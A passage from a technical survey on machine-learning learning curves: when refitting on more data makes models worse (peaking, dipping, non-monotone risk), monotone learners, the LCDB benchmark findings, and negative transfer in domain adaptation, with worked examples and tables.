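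These numbers are weaker evidence against detectors than they appear, because the settings handicapped the detectors. On the artificial data, the error-threshold policy refitted the model when the error rate over the last 200 cases exceeded 27%. The normal rate was 23.8%, and the average over 200 cases has a standard deviation of 3 points by chance alone, so the threshold was only about one standard deviation above normal. When new models took effect quickly, this policy used up its whole budget before the drift began. A longer delay before new models took effect blocked some of the needless refits, and accuracy after an abrupt change rose from 49% to 72%.

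ADWIN had the opposite problem. Its window held 500 results, and by the formula above it could not detect a rise smaller than about 23 points, however it split them. This would explain why it used only 30% of its budget under gradual drift.

Detectors did better in *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), a study of demand forecasts for computer systems. There, refitting when a detector raised an alarm required half as many refits as a monthly schedule and gave lower error on half of the series.

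Late labels make the choice harder, and Dasari did not test them. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) tested them with a policy that uses the outcomes of its earlier decisions to learn when to update a model. The policy outperformed practical rules of thumb, including a fixed schedule that updated equally often, so its advantage over that schedule came from better timing.

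## When refitting on more data makes a model worse, 1989 to 2026

People who refit a model on more data expect it to be at least as good as before, provided the added examples come from the source the model will face. Learning curves show that it can get worse even when results are averaged over many training samples, so an unlucky sample cannot be the reason. Drift cannot be the reason either, because all the data here are i.i.d.

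### Peaking: as many examples as dimensions

Loog and Viering date the first known case to 1989. A linear classifier coded the two classes as −1 and +1, fitted a linear function to those numbers by least squares, and predicted the sign. As the training set grew, the classifier's error fell, then rose to a peak when there were about as many examples as input dimensions, and then fell again. The older name for this is peaking, but many have called it sample-wise double descent since researchers found the same pattern in neural networks.

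Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, isolates the cause. Each input consists of $d$ independent, normally distributed measurements. The label is a linear function of them, with squared coefficients that sum to 1, plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The model is well specified, so the true function is among those the learner can fit.

With fewer examples than measurements, many sets of coefficients fit every example exactly, noise included. Gradient descent, started from zero, finds the one with the smallest sum of squares. With more examples than measurements, an exact fit is impossible and least squares has a single solution. The expected excess risk is approximately

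$$\Big(1-\frac nd\Big)+\sigma^2\,\frac{n}{d-n}\quad\text{for } n<d,\qquad\qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n-d}\quad\text{for } n>d.$$

The term $1-n/d$ is the error from directions that no example has covered yet, and it falls steadily as $n$ grows. The other term is the error from fitting noise, which grows without limit as $n$ approaches $d$.

Two examples are enough to show why. Their inputs are $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 0.01)$, and noise has raised the second label by 0.1. The smallest solution that fits the first example alone sets the second coefficient to zero. To fit both examples exactly, the second coefficient must equal the difference between the labels divided by 0.01, so the noise alone shifts it by 10.

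In high dimensions, nearly every new input close to the peak resembles $(1, 0.01)$. With 990 examples in 1,000 dimensions, a new input has a squared length of about 1,000, but only about 10 of that lies in directions the earlier examples don't cover. An exact fit has to use that small remainder to fit the new example's noise. Benign overfitting requires far more spare directions than examples, and here the 990 examples leave only 10.

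The middle column of this table gives the formulas' results for Nakkiran's settings of 1,000 measurements and a noise variance of 0.01. The last column is for ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared coefficients. It uses the best possible $\lambda$, which is 10 here.

| Examples | Excess risk, no penalty | Excess risk, best penalty |
|---|---|---|
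| 500 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 990 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 1,010 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 1,100 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Adding 90 examples to a training set of 900 raises the excess risk from 0.19 to about 1, the same as from predicting 0 every time. The risk falls back to 0.19 at about 1,050 examples.

The penalty works because the fit no longer has to reproduce every label. In the two-example case, a coefficient of 10 would add $100\lambda$ to the total just to fit a difference of 0.1. Loog and Viering report a proof that the best penalty removes the peak when the inputs vary equally in all directions, as they do here. But the best $\lambda$ depends on the noise and the size of the true coefficients, which the user doesn't know, and a badly tuned penalty may leave a peak.

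Cruder fixes move the number of examples away from the number of dimensions. Researchers have discarded training examples, added noisy copies of them, and even added measurements that are pure noise. Support vector machines, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, don't seem to show the same peak in error. Neural networks can show it, and Nakkiran calls it "extremely unsatisfying" that the field's most popular technique can get worse with more data.

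### Dipping: when the error stays up

A peak in error passes with enough data, but in 2012 Marco Loog and Robert Duin described a lasting rise in error, which they called dipping. The error reaches its lowest point at some finite sample size, then rises and stays above that minimum even with unlimited data.

The nearest-mean classifier gives a simple example. It averages the training inputs of each class and gives a new input the label of the closer average. With one measurement, this is a single cut-off halfway between the two averages. Suppose two classes, "plus" and "minus", are equally common. Every minus case lies at −1. Three quarters of the plus cases lie at 1 and the rest at −99. The best cut-off is at 0, with plus above it, and misclassifies only the plus cases at −99, which are 12.5% of all cases.

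Now train on $n$ examples of each class. If all the plus examples lie at 1, the classifier finds the cut-off at 0. But if $n$ is below 50, a single plus example at −99 pulls the plus average below −1. The classifier then labels low inputs plus and high inputs minus, so it gets every plus case at 1 wrong, which is 37.5% of all cases. The chance that no plus example lies at −99 is $0.75^n$, so the expected error is

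$$37.5\%-25\%\times 0.75^{\,n}.$$

The table compares this with a learner that picks the cut-off with the fewest training mistakes and breaks ties with a coin flip.

| Examples per class | Nearest mean | Fewest training mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.75% | 18.75% |
| 2 | 23.4% | 18.75% |
| 5 | 31.6% | 15.1% |
| 10 | 36.1% | 13.7% |
| Unlimited | 37.5% | 12.5% |

The nearest-mean classifier predicts best when it is trained on one example per class, and at that sample size it always separates its training data. With unlimited data, the average of the plus class converges to −24, and the classifier gets 37.5% of its training examples wrong.

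According to Loog and Viering, dipping requires a misspecified model class and a learner that optimises something other than the measure it is judged by. Both conditions hold here. No single cut-off separates the classes, and an average depends on how far away each example is, which has no bearing on the number of mistakes. The learner in the last column uses the same misspecified class but minimises mistakes, so its error falls to the lowest the class allows.

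With many measurements, minimising mistakes directly is rarely practical, and the usual substitutes, such as the squared loss, are convex. (A loss is convex if its graph never bends downwards, which makes the minimum easy to find.) In *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012) proved that for any convex loss and any error rate above zero, there is a data source on which some linear rule achieves that error rate while the rule with the lowest loss is wrong almost every time.

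Their construction needs only four points. In this version, the best rule has an error of 1%:

| Input | Label | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | +1 | 49.5% |
| −0.001 | −1 | 49.5% |
| −1 | +1 | 0.5% |
| 1 | −1 | 0.5% |

Predicting the sign of the input is right 99% of the time. But the line through the origin with the smallest squared error has a slope of about −0.9, so it predicts the opposite sign and is wrong 99% of the time. The line would need a slope near 1,000 for its predictions at ±0.001 to be close to the labels. Its predictions at the two distant points would then be off by about 1,000, and once squared, those rare errors would add far more to the total than all the common ones.

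This source also produces a learning curve in which error rises sharply with sample size. A sample without distant points gives a slope of 1,000 and an error of 1%, but a single distant point in a sample of up to 1,000 examples reverses the slope. The expected error is therefore about 2% with one example, 10% with ten and 63% with a hundred, and it approaches 99% as the sample grows further.

The near points do such damage because they lie so close to the boundary, and Ben-David and colleagues show that a wider gap limits the harm. Suppose that no input is longer than 1, and that some linear rule gets all but a share $\nu$ of cases right with a distance of at least $M$ to spare. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, is zero for a case on the right side with enough room and rises in a straight line otherwise. The rule that minimises it has an error of at most

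$$\Big(\frac1M+1\Big)\,\nu.$$

The bound holds because a mistake always has a hinge loss of at least 1, while the good rule has a loss of at most $1/M+1$ on any case it fails to classify correctly with margin $M$. With $\nu=1\%$ and $M=0.1$, the bound is 11%, and no convex loss can guarantee less than half of that. The worst case for squared hinge loss grows with the square of $1/M$, so the choice of loss matters most when many cases lie near the boundary. For the four points above, $M$ is 0.001, so the bound is useless.

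Other learners also dip. Loog and Viering cite an experiment in which the decision-tree program C4.5, which picks one split at a time, got worse with more examples. The label depended on whether the number of yes-or-no features present was odd or even. Negative transfer, in which data from another source makes a model worse, also fits their description.

### Rising risk under the learner's own loss

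*Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* (2019) showed that dipping can occur even when a learner is judged by the same loss it minimises. The paper considers linear models without a constant term that minimise the average squared, absolute or hinge loss on the training examples. If inputs can take any value near zero, and labels need not all be zero, then for every sample size $n$ there is a source on which the expected risk rises from $n$ examples to $n+1$. The source may be different for each $n$, so the theorem does not produce a curve that rises forever. A companion theorem covers the maximum likelihood estimate of a normal distribution's variance when the mean is known.

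An example needs only two points. The input is 0.1 in 99.9% of cases and 1 in the remaining 0.1%, and the label is always 1. The learner fits a line through the origin by least squares. If its sample contains only the common point, it chooses a slope of 10, which fits that point perfectly but predicts 10 for the rare one. The expected loss is $0.001\times 81=0.081$. If the sample contains only the rare point, the slope is 1 and the prediction for the common point is 0.1 instead of 1, which raises the expected loss to about 0.81.

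Averaged over all samples, the risk is 0.0817 with one example, 0.0824 with two and 0.0831 with three. It keeps rising to about 0.096 at around 70 examples, and at 500 it is still slightly higher than with one. With unlimited data it falls to 0.0736, the lowest risk possible for a line through the origin.

The curve rises because a larger sample is more likely to contain the rare point. Let $q$ be the probability of the rare point, and let $L_m$ be the loss on the common point when one rare example and $m$ common ones make up the sample. For small $q$, the risk is approximately

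$$R_n\approx q\,\big(81+n\,L_{n-1}\big),\qquad L_m=\frac{0.81}{(1+0.01m)^2}.$$

The chance that the sample contains the rare point grows in proportion to $n$. The harm that point does shrinks as common examples accumulate, but slowly at first. The risk rises as long as $(n+1)L_n$ exceeds $nL_{n-1}$. Moving the common point closer to zero makes $L_m$ shrink even more slowly, so the proof can produce a rise at any chosen sample size.

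This problem differs from peaking because the model has only one coefficient and the rise can occur at any $n$. It also differs from dipping, because the curve eventually recovers. It is consistent with the bounds of learning theory, which set an upper limit on the risk. That limit falls as the sample grows, but the risk can rise while staying below it.

The absolute loss produces a sawtooth curve. With the same two points, but with the rare one making up 10% of cases, the fitted slope is always either 1, with a risk of 0.81, or 10, with a risk of 0.90. Each rare example counts as much as ten common ones, and a tie goes to the smaller slope. One rare example is enough to produce the better slope, 1, in samples of up to 11, but two are required in a sample of 12. Going from 11 to 12 examples therefore lowers the chance of getting the better slope from 69% to 34% and raises the expected risk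 from 0.838 to 0.869. The risk then falls until 22 examples and jumps again at 23. Loog and Viering report that this pattern continues forever.

Regularization removes the peak in linear regression, but it can also make risk rise with more data. *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* includes a case in which the risk of plain least squares falls steadily as data is added, but adding a small penalty makes it rise.

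### A prior that was already right

More data can hurt even a Bayesian with a correct model. Loog and Viering take an example from Peter Grünwald and Wojciech Kotłowski in which a forecaster predicts the flips of a fair coin, but starts by treating every frequency of heads as equally credible. Before the first flip, the forecaster gives heads its true probability of 1/2, so the expected log loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.693, the lowest any forecast can achieve.

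After one flip, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 2/3 to whichever side came up. The expected loss on the next flip is then

$$\tfrac12\ln\tfrac32+\tfrac12\ln 3\approx 0.752.$$

After two flips it is 0.765, and from there it falls back towards 0.693.

The forecaster has made no mistake in reasoning. Averaged over coins whose frequencies really are spread as the forecaster assumed, further flips never raise the expected loss. Learning about biased coins requires paying attention to early flips, and for a fair coin those flips are misleading. A penalty on large coefficients can have the same effect if the true coefficients are close to zero. (The Bayesian regression that SafeBayes repairs also had a hump in its learning curve, but there the model was wrong.)

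### Learners that never get worse

A learner is monotone if its expected risk never rises with more data. A learner that ignores its data is monotone, and so is one that memorises the labels of its training inputs and gives every other input the same default label. The useful question is whether a monotone learner can also approach the best rule in its class.

Viering's 2019 remedy replaces the current model only if the new one does significantly better on validation data. With high probability, the error rate then never rises. According to Loog and Viering, the learner may improve more slowly as a result.

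Such a wrapper can choose only among the models the underlying learner produces. Suppose it always identifies the better model correctly and starts with a nearest-mean classifier trained on one example per class. Three times out of four, the first model has the best possible error of 12.5%, and the wrapper keeps it. Otherwise the first plus example lies at −99, and because every larger training set also contains that example, practically every later model has an error of 37.5%. The expected error stays at 18.75% however much data arrives. The wrapper prevents the error from rising, but a learner that minimised mistakes would have reached 12.5%.

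The algorithm in Mhammedi's *Risk-Monotonicity in Statistical Learning* (2020) uses no separate validation set. At step $k$, it trains the underlying learner on the first $k$ training examples and compares the resulting rule with the current one on those same examples. Both rules may have lower loss on these examples than on new data, so the algorithm switches only if the new rule's average loss is lower by more than a margin that allows for this.

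That margin can be large. For a class of a million rules, 1,000 examples and a 5% tolerance for error, a simple bound that covers the whole class would require an error rate about 19 percentage points lower. Mhammedi's margin is smaller when the two rules have nearly the same loss on most examples, so a smaller improvement can be enough.

Mhammedi's algorithm guarantees, with a probability that the user sets, that the risk never rises after an initial number of examples. Its excess risk is at most three times that of the underlying learner, plus a term that shrinks as data accumulate. The guarantee requires a bounded loss, so it does not cover squared loss with unbounded labels. The algorithm may have to train the learner once for every example, and Mhammedi did not test it on real data.

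Being monotone with high probability is also different from being monotone in expectation, which is what a learning curve shows. Mhammedi originally claimed that a variant of the algorithm was monotone in expectation, but Olivier Bousquet and his collaborators found an error in the proof. The corrected theorem allows the expected risk to rise by a small amount at each step, and one can make that amount shrink as fast as any chosen inverse power of the sample size.

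Bousquet and five co-authors closed this gap for classification in 2022, using what Loog and Viering describe as a general but sophisticated transformation that makes a learner's error rate monotone. It follows that every class that is learnable in the standard sense has a monotone learner. A class is learnable in this sense if enough i.i.d. examples, whatever their source, bring a learner close to the best rule in the class. The work drew on a proof that a classifier can be monotone for every source and still approach the lowest possible error, which disproved a conjecture in a 1996 textbook. Loog and Viering left the question open for losses without an upper limit, such as the squared loss.

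### Maximum likelihood with a correct model

Most practitioners use standard methods without a wrapper, so it matters which of those methods are already monotone. Estimating a mean by averaging the observations is monotone, because its excess squared error is the variance of one observation divided by $n$, which always falls as $n$ grows. In 2019 Viering, Mey and Loog asked about the next simplest case, a normal distribution with known mean and unknown variance. They knew that the maximum likelihood estimate of the variance can get worse with more data if the data are not normal, but nobody had shown what happens if the data are normal.

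Sellke and Yin (2025), in *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, proved that the expected log loss then falls with every additional example. For a single variable, the proof fits in a paragraph. Let the mean be 0 and the true variance $v$. The estimate $\hat v$ is the average of the squared observations, and its excess log loss is

$$\tfrac12\Big(\ln\frac{\hat v}{v}+\frac{v}{\hat v}-1\Big).$$

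For normal data, the averages of $\ln(\hat v/v)$ and $v/\hat v$ have known formulas. They give the learning curve

$$\mathcal E_n=\frac12\Big(\psi\big(\tfrac n2\big)-\ln\tfrac n2+\frac{n}{n-2}-1\Big)\qquad\text{for } n>2,$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. Treat $n$ as a continuous number and differentiate the expression in brackets. The result is

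$$\tfrac12\,\psi'\big(\tfrac n2\big)-\frac1n-\frac{2}{(n-2)^2}.$$

Because $\psi'(t)$ is less than $1/t+1/t^2$, the first two terms sum to less than $2/n^2$. The last term subtracts more than that, so the curve always falls. Its value is 0.82 with three examples, 0.36 with four and 0.23 with five. With one or two examples the expected loss is infinite, because the estimated variance can be too close to zero.

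The result also holds for normal distributions in any number of dimensions, with known or unknown mean, and for Gamma distributions with a known shape, which include the exponential distribution. Each additional example also helps less than the one before.

Sellke and Yin's theorem covers linear regression with normal inputs and noise. This is consistent with the peak in Nakkiran's well-specified example, because the risk there rises only while there are fewer examples than dimensions. In that range the expected loss in Sellke and Yin's setting is infinite, and their theorem starts where it becomes finite. The theorem also doesn't cover coin flips. If every flip in the sample lands heads, maximum likelihood gives tails a probability of zero, so the expected log loss is infinite at every sample size.

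OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and an unreleased variant of it found all the proofs. Sellke and Yin posed the problem, asked follow-up questions such as whether the result held in higher dimensions, and checked the answers, but supplied no strategy or intermediate steps. The only mathematical mistake they had to correct was a reversed inequality that did not affect the rest of the argument. OpenAI's *Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2* (2025) adds that outside experts reviewed the proof.

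### How common it is on real data

Loog and Viering write that many practitioners dismiss rising learning curves as a curiosity of artificial examples. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, tested this with 32 learners on 265 classification datasets, most of them ordinary tables of measurements. They trained each learner on 16 examples, then on sets that grew by about 9% at a time, and repeated this with 25 different splits of the data.

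With so many training sizes, some larger ones will look worse than smaller ones by chance. So for each curve, Yan and colleagues found the two sizes between which the average error rose most, and tested whether the rise was consistent across the 25 splits. They divided the usual 5% significance level by the number of possible pairs. A dataset with training sets of up to 1,024 examples has 49 sizes and 1,176 pairs, so the p-value has to be below about 0.00004.

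Even so, about 15% of the curves were ill-behaved. These include curves where error never rises but drops suddenly after a slow start, which is ill-behaved because each additional example is expected to help less than the last. Error rose significantly in just under 10% of the curves. The same analysis found only about 8% of curves ill-behaved in an earlier version of the database, which had fewer training sizes.

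Learners differ much more than the overall rate suggests. The next table covers 72 more carefully selected datasets, with the inputs left on their original scales.

| Learner | Error rises somewhere | Peaks | Dips |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (boosted decision trees) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Logistic regression | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forest | 1.4% | 0% | 1.4% |
| Nearest mean | 4.2% | 0% | 5.6% |
| Neural network (multilayer perceptron) | 18.1% | 8.3% | 2.8% |
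| Ridge classifier | 18.1% | 13.9% | 4.2% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 43.1% | 37.5% | 1.4% |
| Support vector machine, sigmoid kernel | 61.1% | 2.8% | 56.9% |

(Dips can outnumber rises because the test for a dip looks only at the end of the curve, makes fewer comparisons and is therefore less strict.)

Several of these results match the theory. Linear discriminant analysis is a close relative of the 1989 classifier, and its error peaks when there are about as many examples as dimensions. Yan and colleagues left the ridge classifier's penalty at its default strength. When they rescaled every input to lie between 0 and 1, the share of its error curves that rose with more data dropped from 18.1% to 1.4%. This is probably because smaller inputs need larger coefficients, so the same penalty has more effect. The nearest-mean classifier had been known to dip only on artificial examples,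 but it dipped on 4 of the 72 real datasets, and on 14 after the same rescaling.

TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, shows why the 15% figure can be misleading. On the full collection, 74% of its curves were ill-behaved, but its error rose in only 17%. Most of the others improved abruptly. Yan and colleagues suspect that TabNet's default settings don't suit small datasets.

All learners used default settings, so nobody yet knows how many of the rises would remain after tuning. Some apparent dips might also recover with larger datasets. But the correction for multiple comparisons is strict, and a slightly less conservative one raises the share of ill-behaved curves to 19%.

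These shapes matter to anyone who extrapolates a learning curve to decide how many more examples to pay for. The usual formulas assume steady improvement, and the typical squared error of a fitted power law was more than ten times larger on curves that rose than on curves that didn't. Choosing a usually well-behaved learner reduces the risk but does not remove it. Ensemble methods had some of the best records, but they dipped severely on a dataset of endgame positions from the board game Dou Shou Qi, and the cause is unknown.

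## Adding data from another source, 2006 to 2025

A model's error can rise as it gets more training data, even when every example comes from the source on which the model will be judged. That source often has few labelled examples, so people add some from elsewhere, such as another hospital or another product. The added examples reduce estimation error by making the sample larger, but they also pull the model towards the rule that fits their own source.

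Negative transfer occurs when a model trained with added source data has a higher risk on the target than one trained on the target examples alone. *When to Transfer* (2025) calls the drop in error from adding source data the transfer gain, so negative transfer is a gain below zero. According to *Formal Bayesian Transfer Learning via the Total Risk Prior* (2025), preventing negative transfer is still a major open problem, particularly when source data are also limited.

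### A bound with one hidden term

The theory of this trade-off goes back to 2006, when Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, asked when a classifier trained on one source can work on another. Their best-known result, from *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), holds for every rule $h$ in a class $H$:

$$R_T(h)\;\le\;R_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)+\lambda$$

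Here $R_S$ and $R_T$ are the risks on the source and the target. The middle term compares the inputs. Take two rules from the class and measure how often they disagree on source inputs and on target inputs. The $H\Delta H$ divergence is twice the largest difference between those two frequencies that any pair of rules can produce. The last term is the combined error of the best rule for both places:

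$$\lambda=\min_{h\in H}\big[R_S(h)+R_T(h)\big]$$

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the rule that achieves this minimum. On the target, the error rate of $h$ is at most the error rate of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, because the source and target error rates of $h^*$ sum to $\lambda$.

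The cut-off at 0.3 illustrates the terms in two cases. In the first, the range of inputs widens from 0–0.8 to 0–1. In the second, the true edge moves from 0.3 to 0.5 instead.

| Change | Source error | Half the divergence | $\lambda$ | Bound | True target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs spread | 0% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Edge moves | 0% | 0% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

When the inputs spread, cut-offs at 0 and 0.8 disagree on all the source inputs but only 80% of the target inputs, and the difference is the 20%. When the edge moves, the source and target inputs are identical, and the whole loss is in $\lambda$.

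Labelled source examples are enough to estimate the source error, and unlabelled inputs from both places are enough to estimate the divergence. The method is to train a classifier to tell source from target, as for importance weights. The fewer mistakes it makes, the larger the divergence. For linear rules, computing the exact value is intractable, so people use an approximation. But $\lambda$ depends on target labels, and Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with enough of them to estimate $\lambda$ accurately would not need the source. In their experiments they assumed that $\lambda$ was negligible. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists many later bounds that measure the divergence differently, most of which still contain a term of this kind.

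More source data cannot reduce $\lambda$, because $\lambda$ depends on the class and the two distributions, not on the sample. A larger class sometimes can, as when the inputs spread and allowing two cut-offs reduces $\lambda$ to zero. When the edge moves, no class helps, because inputs between 0.3 and 0.5 have the label 1 in the source and 0 in the target, and any rule mislabels them in one or the other. The only remedy is to include each input's origin among the model's features, which causes another problem in the hospital data below.

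### How much weight to give the source

Suppose now that the learner has $n_S$ labelled source examples and a smaller number $n_T$ from the target. It can minimise a weighted mixture of the two training errors, with weight $\alpha$ on the target and $1-\alpha$ on the source. Ben-David and colleagues bound the resulting target risk. Without constants and logarithms, the excess over the best rule in the class is at most about

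$$\sqrt{d\left(\frac{\alpha^2}{n_T}+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{n_S}\right)}+(1-\alpha)A,\qquad A=\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)+\lambda,$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension. The square root is the error from having a limited sample, and it is smallest when every example counts equally. The second term is the cost of learning from the wrong place, and it is smallest when the source counts for nothing.

With the target alone, the bound is $\sqrt{d/n_T}$. Once that is below $A$, any weight on the source makes the bound worse, however many source examples there are. This happens at

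$$n_T=\frac{d}{A^2}.$$

For the moved edge, $d=1$ and $A=0.25$, so the rule is to throw away the source after 16 target examples. For a linear classifier with 1,600 inputs and $A=0.715$, values that Ben-David and colleagues chose to resemble their experiments, the threshold is about 3,130. Below it, the best weight follows from their formula. With 10,000 source examples it gives:

| Labelled target examples | Best $\alpha$ | One target example counts as |
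|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 2.9 source examples |
| 1,000 | 0.27 | 3.8 source examples |
| 2,500 | 0.73 | 11 source examples |
| 3,130 or more | 1 | ignore the source |

They tested the idea by classifying Amazon reviews of clothing, books, DVDs, electronics and kitchenware as favourable or unfavourable, with clothing as the target. Reviews of more distant products gave higher error on clothing reviews, and the best $\alpha$ rose with the number of clothing reviews. The $\alpha$ that minimised an approximation to the bound also gave low test error.

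The bound was useless as a guarantee here because the divergence term alone was well above one half for books and DVDs. The formula is better used as a guide to how the weight should change than as a way to set its exact value. It also needs a value for $\lambda$, and setting $\lambda$ to zero, as the paper did, gives the source too much weight whenever the relation between input and label has changed.

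### What no algorithm can do without target labels

A small divergence and a small $\lambda$ together are enough for success. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved that if the only target data are unlabelled inputs, no method can replace either condition with the assumption of covariate shift.

Their argument for $\lambda$ places the source inputs at odd multiples of a tiny step and the target inputs at even multiples. The source labels are all 0, and the target labels are either all 0 or all 1. Every interval contains nearly the same share of each set of inputs, so the divergence for single cut-offs is close to zero. Covariate shift also holds, because no input occurs in both sets and so no two labels can conflict. The learner gets the same data whether the target labels are 0 or 1, and the target errors of any rule it returns add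 up to 100% across the two cases. So in at least one case, any learner has at least a 50% chance of returning a rule that is wrong on at least half the target distribution.

This is Goodman's problem again. Predicting that the even points share the label of the odd points around them requires an extra assumption about how labels vary. Most people would make that assumption, and they would usually be right. But Ben-David and Urner showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even quite strong assumptions may not be enough in practice. Even if a small class contains a perfect rule for the target, the number of examples required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also found settings where most of those examples can be unlabelled target inputs, which are often much cheaper than labelled ones.

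The impossibility paper includes an example in which importance weighting can make a model worse. The source inputs are uniform on 0 to 1, with label 1 up to 0.85, label 0 from there to 0.95, and label 1 above that. The learner must choose a single cut-off, predicting 1 below it and 0 above. The best cut-off for the source is 0.85, which is wrong only about the top 5%, but all the target inputs lie in that top 5%. If their labels are 1, as in the source, the unweighted learner gets every target case wrong and the weighted learner gets every one right. If their labels are 0, the results are reversed. The learner has the same data in both cases, so the data cannot show whether weighting will help or hurt.

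The bound also led to a popular strategy of training a neural network to turn source and target inputs into features that look alike, so that the divergence disappears. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which the features match and the source error is small, but the target error is large. For example, suppose source inputs run from 0 to 1 with label 1 above 0.5, and target inputs run from 2 to 3 with label 1 below 2.5. Subtracting 2 from the target inputs makes the two input distributions identical, but a cut-off at 0.5 that classifies every source case correctly now gets every target case wrong. Before the subtraction, the rule "1 between 0.5 and 2.5" fitted both source and target, so the new features removed the divergence but raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1.

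### When source data make the target risk rise

An upper bound shows that source data may stop helping, but not that they do harm. In *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift* (2025), Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn worked out the exact risk for a simple case, ridge regression with many inputs. All the training data come from the source. At test time the inputs have the same distribution but the true coefficients differ, which makes this a pure concept shift.

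Two numbers describe the change. The ratio of the length of the new coefficient vector to that of the old one is $\kappa$, and the angle between them is $\theta$. Measure risk as the squared distance between the prediction and the true average outcome, in units of the squared length of the source coefficients, and suppose that all inputs vary equally. With no data, ridge regression predicts 0 every time, so its risk is $\kappa^2$. With unlimited data it finds the source coefficients exactly. Its risk is then the squared distance between the two vectors, which by the law of cosines is

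$$1-2\kappa\cos\theta+\kappa^2.$$

Unlimited data are worse than none if $2\kappa\cos\theta$ is below 1, that is, if $\kappa\cos\theta<\tfrac12$.

The risk also moves steadily from one value to the other. Let $s$ be how far the fitted coefficients reach, on average, in the direction of the source coefficients, from 0 with no data to 1 with unlimited data. If the penalty is tuned for the source, the average squared length of the fitted coefficients is also $s$. Their parts in other directions average out, so expanding the squared distance to the new coefficients gives

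$$R=s-2s\,\kappa\cos\theta+\kappa^2=\kappa^2+s\,(1-2\kappa\cos\theta).$$

Label noise slows the growth of $s$ but does not affect the sign of the bracket. If the coefficients keep their length but rotate so that $\cos\theta=0.3$, the risk is $1+0.4s$, which rises from 1 toward 1.4 as $s$ goes from 0 toward 1. Each batch of source data makes the model worse on the target, even though the model keeps improving on the source.

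Under this condition, more data hurt when all the effects shrink by the same factor to less than half their old size. If the vector of effects keeps its length but changes direction, more data hurt once it turns by more than 60 degrees. If some inputs keep their effects and the rest lose theirs entirely, more data hurt when those that keep their effects account for less than half of the old vector's squared length.

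These results depend on a penalty tuned for the source. With unlimited source data and $\cos\theta=0.3$, multiplying all the fitted coefficients by 0.3 would give a risk of 0.91, which is better than using no data. The source data are therefore useful, but the fitted coefficients are too large for the target. Finding the right factor requires target labels. *Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal* (2025) proves a related result: apart from exceptional cases, the penalty that gives the best source model differs from the one that transfers best.

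If some inputs vary more than others, the risk can fall and then rise as data is added. An input that varies little needs a large coefficient to affect the prediction, and the penalty keeps coefficients from growing large until there is a lot of data. Ridge regression therefore learns the effects of high-variance inputs first. Suppose the high-variance and low-variance inputs each account for half of the signal, and the low-variance ones have no effect at test time. The risk is 0.5 with no data. It falls while the model learns the effects that still hold, then climbs back to 0.5 as the model learns the obsolete ones. If the high-variance inputs lose their effect instead, the risk rises from 0.5 and then falls back to it. The tuned penalty removes peaking, so peaking does not explain either curve.

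Nguyen and colleagues then tested the theory on transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. They trained one to do linear regression in 32 dimensions from examples in its input. Each input listed pairs of $x$ and $y$ that followed one set of coefficients, and the network had to predict $y$ for a final $x$. The training used about a million different sets of coefficients. In the test, the final pair followed different coefficients from the examples before it. The network's weights were frozen, so only the list of examples grew. Longer lists lowered the error when the shift was weak and raised it when the shift was strong, in good agreement with the formula.

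In a further test on inputs with unequal variances, a network trained on such inputs learned to penalise each one according to its variance, which removed the hump from the curve. A network trained on equal variances produced a larger hump than the theory predicts.

They also trained linear classifiers on 10,000 to 60,000 images of handwritten digits or clothing. To imitate a concept shift, they split each test image into components and shuffled the low-variance components among the images, so that those components no longer carried information about the label. When few components were left intact, classifiers trained on more images were less accurate. These shifts are artificial and abrupt, and the exact formulas hold only for linear models with very many inputs. Real data from several sources usually include some from the target, which weakens the effect.

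### Adding a second hospital

Hospital data are a natural test of adding data from another source, because each hospital has few patients of its own and many others collect similar records. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used four public collections of chest X-rays, with 100,000 to 243,000 images each, and nine labels such as "pneumonia" and "no finding". For each label, they trained one image classifier on a single hospital's data and another on data from that hospital and a second one. They tested both classifiers on new images from both hospitals.

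Compton and colleagues split the test images into four groups, with and without the disease at each hospital, and measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the four accuracies. Adding training images from the second hospital lowered it in 47 of 108 comparisons, or 43%. This is surprising because the test included images from both hospitals, so the added images made the training data more like the test data. When the researchers kept the total number of training images fixed, the share rose to 51%, so part of the benefit in the other cases came from having more images.

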